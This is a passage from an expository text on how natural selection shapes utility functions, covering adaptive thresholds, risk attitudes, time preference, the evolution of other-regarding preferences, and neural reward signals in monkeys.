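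When both apply, the reference point is her own last yield plus the change in her neighbours' average. Suppose she gathered 10 units last season and 11 this season, while her neighbours' average went from 12 to 15. Her reference point is 10 + 15 − 12 = 13, so she is unhappy with 11. If her neighbours had averaged 15 in both seasons, her reference point would be 10 and she would be happy with 11. On this account, people mind when others pull ahead, but they get used to neighbours who have always been richer.

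Because the reference point accounts for everything predictable, only luck makes her happy or unhappy. Her average happiness is therefore the same in every season, however much fruit she gathers. This is a version of what psychologists call the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of happiness to return to its usual level after a lasting change for better or worse.

Another remedy is to divide the available happiness among several steps. Robson and Samuelson consider an agent that knows, for example, whether the harvest was good or bad, in a world where harvests vary too quickly for selection to build the right response into its utility function. If the example had only the two kinds of season described, *V* could rise by half at 0.95 and another half at 5.95. It would then separate the two trees by about 0.02 in either season, half as much as a single step that was always in the right place.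 Many kinds of season would produce many small steps, making the function nearly smooth. This makes the theory more realistic, since few people are always either ecstatic or miserable.

### Thresholds where outcomes are common

Robson had already proposed a simpler model in 2001, which he compares to a voltmeter. If you set the meter's range too high, the needle hardly moves, and if you set it too low, it jumps to the end of the scale. To get a useful reading, you first have to roughly guess the voltage.

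In his model, an animal chooses between two outcomes drawn independently from the same distribution, and *F*(*y*) is the probability that an outcome is below *y*. The animal has a single threshold *c* and can tell only whether each outcome is above or below it. If the outcomes fall on opposite sides, it picks the better one. If they fall on the same side, it guesses and is wrong half the time. The probability of a mistake is therefore

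½*F*(*c*)² + ½(1 − *F*(*c*))²,

which is smallest when *F*(*c*) = ½. The threshold should be at the median, and the animal then makes a mistake a quarter of the time.

An animal with *N* thresholds sorts outcomes into *N* + 1 intervals and makes mistakes only when both outcomes fall into the same one. If the intervals have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of a mistake is half the sum of their squares. This sum is smallest when all the intervals are equally likely, which makes the chance of a mistake

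(*N* + 1) × ½ × 1/(*N* + 1)² = 1/[2(*N* + 1)].

With nine thresholds, for example, each interval should contain a tenth of the outcomes, and the animal makes a mistake 5% of the time.

The simplest measure of utility in this model is the number of thresholds that an outcome exceeds. As *N* grows, the proportion of thresholds exceeded approaches *F*(*y*), the outcome's percentile rank. A meal better than 70% of the meals an animal encounters then has a utility of 0.7, whether it weighs ten grams or a kilogram. Utility rises fastest where outcomes are most common, so it is S-shaped if outcomes cluster around a typical value. Robson points out that utility stays relative in this way even when discrimination takes so few resources that mistakes practically disappear.

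Placing thresholds well requires some knowledge of *F*, which can change within an animal's lifetime. *Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) shows that a very simple rule is enough. Whenever an outcome lands between two thresholds, both move a small fixed distance towards each other. A threshold therefore moves up when an outcome lands in the interval just above it, and down when one lands in the interval just below. It drifts until outcomes are equally likely to land in either interval. When this is true of every threshold, all the intervals are equally likely, which is the best arrangement. The thresholds never stop jittering. Small enough moves make the jitter negligible, but they also slow the adjustment.

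The rule requires no memory of past outcomes and no knowledge of the distribution. For an animal with two thresholds, Robson and colleagues prove that no other similarly simple rule leads to the best arrangement. They ask which rule would work well and assume that selection found it, a shortcut that the biologist Alan Grafen called the phenotypic gambit, rather than modelling how the rule would evolve. Their results show that a nervous system could adapt in this way with very little machinery, but not that any animal's nervous system does.

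Robson and Robalino simulated an agent with nine thresholds. For the first 20,000 periods, outcomes were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the thresholds settled near 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. For the next 80,000 periods, the distribution was *F*(*y*) = *y*⁵, in which half of all outcomes are above 0.87. Average utility rose sharply and then fell back to its original level, even though the improvement in outcomes was permanent.

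Under the old distribution, outcomes exceeded an average of 4.5 of the nine thresholds. Just after the change, they exceed an average of 7.8. The agent is much happier (if utility is something it feels), but it chooses worse because most outcomes now fall in the top few intervals. Its chance of a mistake rises from 5% to nearly 14%. As the thresholds move up to the new deciles, from about 0.63 to 0.98, the happiness fades and the accuracy returns, so in this theory the hedonic treadmill is a side effect of keeping choices accurate.

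If outcomes keep improving, the thresholds always lag slightly behind. Suppose an agent has one threshold, and each period its income rises by a tenth of the distance the threshold can move. To rise as fast as income, the threshold must move up 55% of the time and down 45% of the time, so 55% of outcomes are above it. Average utility is then 0.55 instead of 0.5 while the growth lasts. Robson and Robalino suggest that this could help explain why wages tend to rise the longer people stay in a job, even for intercity bus drivers, who have little room to improve at their work. It might also explain why reported life satisfaction rises with income within a country but less clearly as the whole country grows richer. Other explanations fit both patterns, including the simpler one that people compare themselves with their neighbours.

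### How much precision is worth

Counting mistakes gives a wrong choice between two nearly identical meals the same weight as a wrong choice between a feast and a crumb. Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, instead judges utility functions by how much fitness is lost through mistakes. He finds that utility should be steep where choices are frequent and mistakes lose a lot of fitness. According to Robson and colleagues, his criterion makes the best density of thresholds proportional to *f*^(2/3), where *f* is the probability density of outcomes. Minimising the number of mistakes makes it proportional to *f* itself.

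A short calculation confirms the exponent. Suppose that around some outcome the thresholds are a distance *w* apart. Two outcomes both fall into the same gap with probability (*fw*)². The animal then picks the worse one half the time, and the two differ by *w*/3 on average, so the expected loss from the gap is *f*²*w*³/6. If there are *k* = 1/*w* thresholds per unit of outcome, the loss per unit is *f*²/(6*k*²), and adding thresholds reduces it at a rate of *f*²/(3*k*³). In the best arrangement this rate is the same everywhere, because otherwise moving a threshold to where the rate is higher would reduce the total loss. So *k*³ must be proportional to *f*², and *k* to *f*^(2/3). Where outcomes are eight times rarer, the animal should have a quarter as many thresholds, rather than an eighth. Rare outcomes get more than a proportional share of thresholds because the gaps between them are wider,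 which makes each mistake larger.

The simple adjustment rule no longer works perfectly with this criterion, because a single threshold should be at the mean, and an animal that sees only whether outcomes are above or below the threshold can find the median but not the mean. Robson and colleagues therefore make each threshold's chance of moving proportional to the square root of the width of the gap in which the outcome landed. This comes close to the best arrangement when there are many thresholds, and it produces the same exponent of two thirds.

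The fitness criterion also shows how little precision an animal needs. If outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an animal that picks at random between two gets 0.5 on average, and one with perfect discrimination gets 0.667. With evenly spaced thresholds, the share of this gain that the animal misses is 1/(*N* + 1)²:

| Thresholds | Chance of a mistake | Share of the possible gain missed |
|---|---|---|
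| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 10% | 4% |
| 9 | 5% | 1% |
| 99 | 0.5% | 0.01% |

An animal that can only tell good from bad already gets three quarters of the possible benefit of choosing. One that can distinguish ten grades, which takes nine thresholds, gets 99%, so going to 99 thresholds would add less than 1% of the possible benefit. Coarse perception isn't an advantage in itself, but if maintaining each threshold lowers fitness even slightly, selection would stop adding them fairly early. The case for limited discrimination is therefore stronger than the case for bounded utility.

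However, the table covers only one choice between two options. An animal that picks from hundreds of options, or makes the same kind of choice thousands of times, has more to gain from precision. Small advantages also add up over generations, so a difference of less than 1% could affect selection if an extra threshold required almost no resources. Nobody knows what resources a threshold would require in a real brain, or whether brains have anything that corresponds to one.

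Thresholds are a simplification, because real perception is unlikely to jump at a precise point. Robson and Robalino describe a smoother model that Netzer, Robson, Steiner and Kocourek proposed in 2024. In this model, the brain uses a curved function to encode each outcome as a signal, and noise blurs the signal. The individual can observe each outcome many times before choosing, so the noise averages out. If it also understands how the possible outcomes of a gamble relate to one another, it can work back from the signals to the real amounts and choose as if it valued those amounts directly. The curve affects its choices only if it misunderstands the gamble, for example by taking two different outcomes for one. It then averages the signals and treats the average as the value of the gamble.

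A limited signal therefore doesn't always lead to bounded utility. Suppose the signal for an amount *r* is *r*/(1 + *r*), which never reaches 1. An amount of 9 gives a signal of 0.9 and an amount of 99 gives 0.99. An individual that decodes these correctly can tell that the second amount is eleven times the first and choose accordingly, even though the signals differ by only 10%. But if it averages the signals without decoding them, it will behave as if no amount could be worth more than 1.

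### Decision utility and experienced utility

A moving reference point could undermine choices whose effects last, because people who knew they would get used to whatever they chose might see no reason to choose well. Robson and Samuelson argue that selection could avoid this by keeping people from foreseeing how much they will adapt. They distinguish decision utility, which guides a choice, from experienced utility, which the person feels afterwards.

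Suppose someone chooses between two valleys and then has to find food in the one she has chosen. The choice of valley brings an average of 10 units of fitness if she picks the better one and 6 if she picks the worse one. Foraging well later adds an average of 2 in either valley. Luck varies the outcome of each stage with a standard deviation of 1. When she chooses a valley, the best decision utility has its step at 12, her highest expected total. She has a 50% chance of exceeding that total if she picks the better valley and a 0.2% chance if she picks the worse one, so she strongly prefers the better valley.

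Once she has settled in a valley, only foraging still matters, so the step should move to wherever it best guides her foraging. It moves to 12.5 if the first stage brought her 10.5 units in the better valley, and to 8.2 if it brought her 6.2 in the worse one. In either case she will be happy half the time, as long as she forages well. If she had foreseen this and cared only about how happy she would end up, she would have been indifferent between the valleys. In this model, an agent that fails to anticipate the shift leaves more descendants than one that anticipates it.

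Robson and Samuelson offer this as an explanation of what the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman called the focusing illusion. Students in Michigan expected people in Los Angeles to be more satisfied with their lives, but students in the two places reported about the same satisfaction. Schkade and Kahneman conclude that someone might well move to California in the mistaken belief that it would make them happier. In Robson and Samuelson's model, this mistaken expectation leads to the choice that maximises fitness, even though the move may not make the person happier.

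Foresight is less of a problem in Rayo and Becker's model, where the gatherer feels happiness after every season. She could slack off this season to lower next season's reference point, but she would lose as much expected happiness now as she gained later, so she would be worse off if she discounted the future at all. Robson and Samuelson's agent needs to be naive because its first choice is rewarded only through a feeling that comes after the reference point has shifted. We can't tell from the students' forecasts whether human naivety evolved for this reason. People might also overestimate the effect of moving simply because they are poor at predicting their feelings, which Rayo and Becker's model allows too.

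### Three meanings of bounded utility

A claim that evolved agents have bounded utility could be about the strength of a signal in the brain, the value of resources such as food, or the value of outcomes that no ancestor ever encountered. Selection affects each of these differently.

Rayo and Becker assume a limit on the signal, as do Robson and Samuelson. This is physically plausible, since no neuron can fire infinitely fast. Robson's threshold model has a similar limit, because an agent with nine thresholds has only ten levels of utility. But that agent chooses between outcomes it has already seen, not between gambles, so only the order of the levels matters. The model therefore explains why an agent might fail to distinguish two very large prizes, but we can't use it to work out what odds the agent would accept to win one.

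Selection can also bound the value of resources regardless of how strong a signal the brain can produce. Robson and Robalino show that when risk falls independently on each individual, selection favours those who maximise expected offspring. Their utility for an amount of food *r* is then the expected number of offspring it leads to, *f*(*r*). Suppose *f*(*r*) is 8*r*/(*r* + 4). Four units of food lead to 4 expected offspring and 36 units to 7.2, but no amount leads to more than 8, because the parent runs out of time or nest space. Such an individual would not give up a certain four units for less than a 50% chance of any amount of food, however large.

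This is the best argument that selection itself favours bounded utility, but its scope is limited. Food has to stop producing extra offspring altogether, and diminishing returns are not enough. The forager whose offspring depended on the square roots of its berries and fish had diminishing returns without any upper limit. For real animals the limit is probably there, since no parent can turn unlimited food into unlimited young. It applies to food, though, and not to offspring. An individual that could have 4 offspring for certain, or a 1% chance of 500, would do better by selection's standard to take the chance, because it averages 5. (When a risk strikes all members of a type together, selection instead favours the type with the highest average logarithm of offspring, which has no upper limit either.)

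A more direct argument for bounded utility is that agents with unbounded utility would keep giving up certain meals for tiny chances of enormous prizes, and their lineages would die out. This argument has some force in small populations. Suppose a type has a thousand members, and each takes a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Those who lose have a tenth fewer offspring on average, so the type shrinks by about 10% each generation. Its members will take the gamble about 10,000 times in total before the type disappears, which gives it only about a 1% chance of ever winning. Even if the prize were large enough to make the gamble excellent on average, the type would usually die out before winning it.

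An animal doesn't need bounded utility to avoid being harmed by gambles that offer a tiny chance of an astronomical prize. It could treat very small probabilities as zero, or ignore prizes that it has never seen anyone win. Either habit would have protected its ancestors as well as bounded utility would, so their survival doesn't show which of the three they had. Few animals are ever offered such a gamble, and describing one takes language, so selection probably didn't often act on how animals respond to them.

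Selection cannot act on differences in how animals value outcomes that their ancestors never met. Two types of animal might make identical choices about every meal their ancestors ever found, even though utility stops rising just above the largest of those meals in one type and never stops rising in the other. Neither type can outreproduce the other until larger meals turn up. How an animal values outcomes beyond that range therefore depends on how its brain happens to extend a scale that evolved for smaller ones.

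If the scale is adaptive, the answer can also change with experience. An agent whose thresholds all lie between 0 and 1 can't tell a prize of 6 from a prize of 7, and it wouldn't take any extra risk for the larger one. Once it has experienced outcomes between 5 and 8 for a while, its thresholds will have moved into that range and the difference will matter to it. So no fixed amount will satisfy it permanently, even though its utility is always bounded.

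## What fitness maximisation implies about risk, time and other individuals

Which option most raises an animal's fitness depends on whether the same chance events affect others, and on whether the individuals it deals with share its genes. Two animals with identical options can therefore do best if their brains grade those options by different objectives.

### Independent and shared risks

If each member of a type leaves either one offspring or four, with equal chances, and then dies, the type's growth depends on whether its members share their luck. If their luck is independent, about half of a large population leaves one and half leaves four, so the type multiplies by 2.5 every generation. If the weather instead determines the number for all members at once, the type multiplies by 1 in a bad generation and by 4 in a good one. When half the generations are bad, this is equivalent to multiplying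 by √(1 × 4) = 2 every generation. After ten generations, the type with independent luck has multiplied by about 9,500 and the type with shared luck by about 1,000 (if five of its generations were good). A rival type whose members always average 2.25 offspring has multiplied by about 3,300.

Members of the two gambling types face exactly the same odds. Nothing in an individual's own prospects explains why selection should make it accept one gamble and refuse the other. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, worked out the general rule. Economists call risk idiosyncratic if it falls independently on each individual, and aggregate if it strikes all individuals of a type together. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the probabilities of the shared states, such as wet and dry years, and let *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on be the type's average number of offspring in each state.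 Selection favours the type with the highest value of

*p*₁ ln *m*₁ + *p*₂ ln *m*₂ + …

Within a state, independent luck averages out across individuals, so only the mean matters. Across states, growth compounds, as in Brandon's example, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

The rule can favour a gamble that gives an individual worse odds. Suppose that an independent gamble gives four offspring with probability 0.4 and one otherwise. Any individual that maximised expected utility over its own offspring, and valued four offspring above one, would prefer the shared gamble, which gives four offspring half the time. But the independent gamble averages 2.2 offspring, so the type that takes it outgrows the type that takes the shared one.

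The same difference applies to food. Suppose again that *r* units of food lead to 8*r*/(*r* + 4) expected offspring, and that an animal has an even chance of finding 4 units or 36. If each animal's luck is independent, an animal should be willing to swap the gamble for a guaranteed 9.3 units. If every member of its type finds the same amount, it should accept as little as 8.2. Both figures are far below the average of 20 units because of diminishing returns, and shared risk makes the second lower still.

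### Why the logarithm does not bound utility

Selection for the highest average logarithm produces utility with no lower bound, although the number of young that a parent can raise limits it from above in practice. Each tenfold fall in a type's average number of young lowers the logarithm by 2.3, and at zero the logarithm is minus infinity. By this standard, a type should refuse any shared gamble that might leave all its members childless, whatever the prize, because one such generation ends the lineage.

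In an example from Brennan and Lo's *The Origin of Behavior* (2011), one action leads to three offspring in 60% of generations and none in the rest, while a second action leads to three offspring exactly when the first leads to none. The first action gives an individual more offspring on average (1.8 against 1.2), but if everyone chooses it, the population dies out in the first bad generation. The population grows fastest if each individual picks the first action 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, which gives a growth factor of 1.53 per generation. In experiments, people and other animals often match probabilities in this way, apparently to their own disadvantage. The model offers one explanation, though the pattern might also come from a simple learning habit that has nothing to do with shared risk.

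Such mixing also limits the advantage of logarithmic utility. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, offers a proof that a population with logarithmic utility will almost certainly outgrow one with any other preference, provided everyone in a population chooses alike. Heller and Nehama (2021), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, consider a choice between one offspring for certain and a shared gamble that gives an average of 4 or 0.25 offspring with equal chances. A type that always takes the certain option has a growth factor of 1, as does a type that always gambles. If half the members gamble, the type averages 2.5 offspring in good generations and 0.625 in bad ones, so its growth factor is 1.25. The type must renew this mix every generation, because gamblers who had only gambling offspring would again have a growth factor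 of 1. Parents must therefore have children with varied attitudes to risk, or each individual must decide by something like an internal coin toss.

In this mixed population, an individual can't do better by switching options if it counts its share of the next generation instead of its number of offspring. The certain option brings 1.6 times the population average in a bad generation (1/0.625) and 0.4 times the average in a good one (1/2.5). The gamble brings 0.4 times the average in a bad generation and 1.6 times in a good one, so both options have an expected value of 1 relative to the average. Several biologists and economists therefore argue that an individual should maximise its expected number of offspring relative to the population average. An animal with this objective would in effect care how others fare, because each of its offspring counts for more when others have few.

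### How general the result is

In Robson's model everyone breeds at the same moment and then dies. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, let births and deaths happen continuously instead, and much of the difference between the two kinds of risk disappears. Suppose that the whole population grows at a rate *r*₁ half of the time and *r*₂ the other half. After a time *T* its size has multiplied by

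e^(*r*₁*T*/2) × e^(*r*₂*T*/2) = e^((*r*₁ + *r*₂)*T*/2),

which is the same as steady growth at the average rate. Selection then favours the same attitude to shared and to independent variation in birth and death rates.

Robatto and Szentes make an exception for disasters that kill many individuals at once. In an interview with the Wisconsin School of Business, Robatto gives earthquakes and floods as examples, and contrasts them with changes in the supply of food and water. If each individual independently faces a 10% risk of death, a large population shrinks to 0.9 of its size. A one-in-five chance that half the population dies also gives each individual a 10% risk, but over many repetitions the population shrinks to a geometric average of 0.87 of its size each time.

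The two results are consistent, as Robson and Samuelson (2019) show in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*. Multiplying by 1 or by 4 in a generation means growing at a rate of 0 or 1.39. These rates average 0.69, which corresponds to a growth factor of 2. The shared gamble is therefore as good as steady growth at the average rate, but worse than steady growth at the average factor of 2.5. They argue that which comparison fits real animals depends on childhood.

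If newborns could breed at once, growth would rise in proportion to the birth rate, and shared variation in births would do no harm. In a species that takes years to mature, a faster-growing population has a larger share of members too young to breed, so each further increase in the birth rate adds less to growth. With a constant birth rate *μ* from age *M* onwards, and leaving deaths aside, the growth rate *λ* satisfies

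*μ* = *λ*e^(*λM*).

Suppose females mature at 15 and then have 0.1 daughters a year. The population grows at about 4.8% a year. If the birth rate instead switches between 0.05 and 0.15, staying at each long enough for the mix of ages to settle, growth averages only 4.6%. Robson and Samuelson calculate a coefficient of risk aversion of 0.66 for such a population, on a scale where 0 means indifference to shared risk and 1 corresponds to Robson's logarithm. Much of the aversion to shared risk in Robson's original result therefore remains for creatures with a human life history.

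This does not hold at every age, however. Shared variation in the fertility of the young alone can speed up population growth. In good times the population grows faster and becomes younger, so more of its members are at the age that benefits. Shared variation in the fertility of older adults has the opposite effect. If higher income raises fertility, selection should make people seek shared risks when young and avoid them later, and Robson and Samuelson suggest that this may be why people move out of the stock market as they age. That shift is weak evidence for the model, since older people also have fewer working years to make up a loss. Robson and Robalino think that theory alone can't settle how people treat shared risk, and they point to a laboratory test in which people took slightly fewer risks when others shared the outcome.

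### Choosing after some of the luck is known

Animals often learn how some uncertain events turned out before they have finished choosing. An individual that maximises expected utility can then both carry out the plan that looked best beforehand, which economists call dynamic consistency, and consider only what can still happen, which they call consequentialism. An individual that doesn't maximise expected utility generally cannot do both. Sadowski and Sarver (2026), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences*, find that selection favours keeping to the plan and systematically violating consequentialism.

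Robson's rule, which their model extends, shows how this could help. Suppose that each member of a type tosses its own coin. Heads gives it a fixed number of offspring, and tails gives it a choice between a certain 2.25 offspring and the shared gamble on one or four. If heads brings ten offspring and everyone with tails gambles, the type averages 5.5 in bad generations and 7 in good ones, for a growth factor of 6.20, compared with 6.13 if they take the certain option. If heads brings no offspring, gambling gives a factor of 1 and the certain option gives 1.13. So an individual with tails should gamble in the first case and play safe in the second, although its own options are identical. The best choice differs because the offspring of those who tossed heads carry the type through a bad generation only in the first case.

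An earlier paper by Sadowski and Sarver, *Adaptive Preferences* (2024), connects shared risk with ambiguity aversion, the dislike of gambles whose odds are unknown. A change in climate, for example, affects everyone, and its odds are harder to know than those of a coin toss. If shared risks usually had unknown odds, an inherited caution about them would look like a dislike of unknown odds. People show that dislike even in experiments where only their own money is at stake, so the explanation must also assume that the caution evolved as a general habit.

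### Time

Selection also determines how many offspring next year make up for one fewer this year. Consider a population that multiplies by a factor *λ* each year. Today's mothers of age *a* were born *a* years ago, when the number of births was smaller by a factor of *λ*ᵃ. A share *l*ₐ of them survived, and each now has *x*ₐ offspring on average. Adding up the births to mothers of all ages, and dividing by the total number of births today, gives the Euler–Lotka equation:

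1 = *l*₁*x*₁/*λ* + *l*₂*x*₂/*λ*² + *l*₃*x*₃/*λ*³ + …

Two life histories are equally fit if they lead to the same *λ*. An individual that gives up one expected offspring this year must therefore gain *λ*/*S* next year if it survives, where *S* is its chance of surviving until then. With growth of 2% a year and survival of 98%, this is 1.02/0.98, or about 1.04. Selection therefore favours discounting later offspring by about 4% a year. Half of this discount reflects the risk of dying first, and the other half arises because a child born earlier starts reproducing sooner, which is an advantage while the population is growing.

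Population growth can't have contributed much to human impatience, because the human population's average growth rate over nearly two million years must have been close to zero. That leaves mortality, which Robson and Robalino put at perhaps 2% a year for ancestral adults. To explain a discount rate nearer 5%, they turn to shared disasters. A disaster that kills the same fraction at every age leaves the trade-off between early and late offspring unchanged, so the discount rate follows the rate at which the population would grow if nobody died. They calculate this rate as 5.5% a year, using birth rates like those of the Ache, a hunter-gatherer people of Paraguay. Ordinary deaths offset 2 percentage points of that growth, and disasters must offset the rest.

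The disasters would have to be severe. Killing half the population every twenty years on average would be enough, as would killing 97% once a century. Robson and Robalino point to genetic evidence that the human line fell from about 100,000 individuals to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. A single collapse is little evidence that such disasters recurred every century, so although the mechanism is sound, we can only guess how large its effect was in human history.

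### When self-interest is stable

An individual that follows Robson's rule takes account of what happens to others without caring about them. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) reviews models of whether selection would make individuals care about others. In these models, individuals inherit preferences and use them to choose how to treat others, and how much they reproduce depends on the results of those choices.

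Alger and Weibull (2018) ask in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* when pure self-interest would survive. A self-interested individual cares only about its own material payoff, which stands in for fitness. To test a preference, they imagine a population in which everyone has it, add a few mutants with a different preference, and let each individual settle on the choice that is best by its own standard. The original preference is stable if its holders get higher material payoffs than the mutants while the mutants are rare.

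Self-interest passes this test if the population is large, partners meet at random and nobody can see anyone else's preferences. A rare mutant then almost always deals with self-interested individuals, who treat it as they treat each other, so it can do no better than a self-interested individual would in its place.

Selection can favour preferences that are not purely self-interested when players can see each other's preferences. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Self-interested players always defect. Suppose some mutants recognise each other, cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. If they make up 1% of the population and pairs form at random, they average 1.01 per game, against 1 for the rest, so they spread. This result depends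 on a signal that nobody can fake, because an impostor could defect against the mutants and get 4 each time.

Being known to be aggressive can also be an advantage. Suppose two individuals meet over a resource worth 4. If both yield, they get 2 each; if only one fights, it takes everything; and if both fight, each gets −1. Self-interested individuals who meet each other fight two thirds of the time and average 0.67. A mutant that is known always to fight gets the full 4 against a self-interested opponent, because the opponent does better to back down. These mutants spread until they make up 10/13 of the population. Both types then average only 0.15, so selection has left the whole population worse off.

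Visible altruism can pay without altruists ever meeting each other. Alger and Weibull describe a model by Bester and Güth in which an individual that puts in effort *x* while its partner puts in *y* earns

(*b* − *x*)*x* + *cxy*.

If *c* is positive, each partner's effort makes the other's more productive. An altruist works harder, its partner sees this and works harder in response, and the altruist ends up ahead. The stable preference gives a weight of 1 − *c*/2 to one's own payoff and *c*/2 to the partner's. If *c* is 0.5, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If *c* is −0.5, they are 1.25 and −0.25, and the negative weight on the partner's payoff is spite. Alger and Weibull suggest that people who depended on hunting big game together might have evolved more altruism than people who lived on scattered roots and berries. The model cannot test this suggestion, and it also assumes that partners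 know each other's preferences exactly.

### A preference for doing what one would want others to do

Self-interest can also fail when preferences are hidden, if individuals with the same inherited preference meet more often than they would by chance. This happens among relatives, and among neighbours in species that do not travel far. Let *σ* be the probability that a rare mutant's partner is also a mutant. For full siblings, *σ* is one half if a single copy of the mutant gene produces the preference.

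A mutant that plays *z* in a population where everyone else plays *y* meets another mutant with probability *σ*. Writing π(*z*, *y*) for the payoff from playing *z* against *y*, its average is

(1 − *σ*) π(*z*, *y*) + *σ* π(*z*, *z*).

Alger and Weibull show that selection favours individuals whose utility function has exactly this form:

*u*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − *κ*) π(*x*, *y*) + *κ* π(*x*, *x*), with *κ* = *σ*.

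Such an individual gives some weight to its actual payoff and some to what it would earn if its partner acted as it does. When everyone maximises this function, the population already plays the strategy that would be best for a rare mutant, so a mutant that plays anything else gains no advantage. Alger and Weibull call this type *Homo moralis* because the second term resembles Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. When *κ* = 0, the function reduces to ordinary self-interest.

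Suppose that players in the prisoner's dilemma above can cooperate with any probability. Neither player wants to change that probability when it is (3*κ* − 1)/(1 + *κ*), or zero if *κ* is below one third. Strangers (*κ* = 0) and half-siblings (*κ* = 1/4) therefore never cooperate. Full siblings (*κ* = 1/2) cooperate a third of the time and get an average payoff of 1.56 each, while clones (*κ* = 1) always cooperate and get 2 each.

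An altruist that gave half weight to its sibling's payoff would also cooperate a third of the time in this game, but altruists and *Homo moralis* can behave differently in other games. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing if they choose differently. If everyone is choosing B, an altruist stays with B, because switching alone would leave both players with nothing. A *Homo moralis* with *κ* = 0.6 switches to A, because it values A at 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and B at 1.

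The theorem reveals less about motives than the formula suggests. It shows that *Homo moralis* is stable against types that behave differently, but selection cannot separate types that behave alike. An animal with a fixed habit of sharing with nest-mates could do just as well as one that asked what would happen if everyone shared. The stable behaviour also depends on how the trait is inherited. If siblings need two copies of a gene to show the trait, the stable behaviour is that of an individual that gives 3/5 of the weight to its own payoff, 1/5 to what it would earn if its sibling acted likewise, and 1/5 to the sibling's payoff.

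### Whether an organism maximises any one thing

The biologist Alan Grafen has argued since 1999 that a single quantity lies behind these different objectives. On his view, biologists can treat an organism as if it were maximising its inclusive fitness, with offspring counted relative to the population average when luck is shared. He supports this with proofs that connect the mathematics of gene frequencies with the mathematics of optimal choice. They show that every individual is doing the best it can with the information and actions available to it if and only if selection is changing no gene's frequency and no available alternative could spread.

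These proofs do not show that populations reach such a state. Selection favours the fittest type available at the time, and as Schulz notes, this need not raise average fitness when a type's success depends on how common it is, as with the bullies. Sickle-cell disease is a different kind of case. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do better than people with none or two. But when both parents have one copy, each child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting two, so the gene's frequency can be stable while many children have a less fit combination. Grafen's conditions exclude this case, because a mutation that gave everyone the protection without the disease would still spread. His result therefore describes where selection would lead if the right mutations kept arising.

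In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that the main condition for describing an organism as an agent with a goal is unity of purpose, which means that its evolved traits must work together towards the same end. A bird's wings, eyes and appetite mostly do, since each helps the bird survive and breed. This unity breaks down when genes in the same body gain from different outcomes.

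Normally a gene has an even chance of passing to each offspring, so it can spread only by helping the organism to breed. Some genes raise these odds, for instance by disabling sperm that don't carry them. Suppose a rare gene passes to 90% of its carriers' offspring instead of half, but reduces how many offspring they have by a fifth. Relative to other versions of the gene, it multiplies by 0.8 × 0.9/0.5 = 1.44 each generation. It spreads even though it makes its carriers less fit, whereas an observer who assumed that organisms maximise their own reproduction would predict that it becomes rarer.

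Defenders of the idea that organisms maximise fitness reply that selection favours genes elsewhere in the genome that block the cheat. Such a gene gives its carriers back the lost fifth of their offspring, and the more harm the cheat does, the more strongly selection favours blocking it. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament whose members combine against anyone who gains at the expense of the rest. This suppression of cheats explains why bodies work as well as they do, but a blocking mutation has to arise first, and a cheat that does little harm may last a long time.

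Genes in the same body can conflict even when none of them cheats. Where females mate with several males, the young in a litter often share a mother but not a father. A gene that a pup inherited from its mother then has an even chance of being in a half-sibling, while a gene from its father is normally absent. Suppose that leaving some milk for a half-sibling lowers the pup's own expected offspring by 1 and raises the half-sibling's by 3. By Hamilton's rule, the maternal gene gains from restraint, since ½ × 3 is more than 1, and the paternal gene loses. Averaging over all the pup's genes gives a relatedness of one quarter, and since ¼ × 3 is less than 1, the rule then counts restraint as a loss, which is wrong for the maternal genes. Some mammalian genes are active only when inherited from a particular parent. In mice, the father's copy of one such gene promotes growth, and the mother's copy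 of another counteracts it. A pup's genes therefore share a purpose only to a degree, since they all gain from a healthy heart but different appetites for milk suit the maternal and paternal ones.

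## Laboratory measurements of how brains and people assign value

Researchers have investigated whether brains contain anything like a utility function by recording from single neurons while monkeys worked for juice, scanning people as they chose between payments, and observing how choices change with the range of rewards. They have found signals that are noisy, limited and often adaptive, as the economists' models assume. But the signals don't always adapt as the models predict, and a signal can adapt without changing what the animal prefers.

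### Dopamine and the utility curves of two monkeys

Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, worked out two rhesus monkeys' utility functions from their choices and compared these functions with the activity of the monkeys' dopamine neurons. The height of a bar on a screen showed an amount of blackcurrant juice, from 0.1 to 1.2 ml. When one bar appeared, the monkey would receive that amount for certain, and when two appeared, it had an even chance of receiving either amount. Each monkey had more than 10,000 trials with each gamble.

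The experimenters gave 0.1 ml of juice a utility of 0 and 1.2 ml a utility of 1. An even gamble between the two then has an expected utility of 0.5, and so does any guaranteed amount that the monkey likes equally well. On one day that amount was 0.76 ml. The experimenters then used an even gamble between 0.1 and 0.76 ml to find the amount with a utility of 0.25, and repeated the process until the points were close enough together to draw a curve. Both monkeys' curves were S-shaped. The monkeys took risks when the amounts were small and avoided them when the amounts were large. The curves were also better than each gamble's average amount of juice at predicting how the monkeys valued 12 new gambles.

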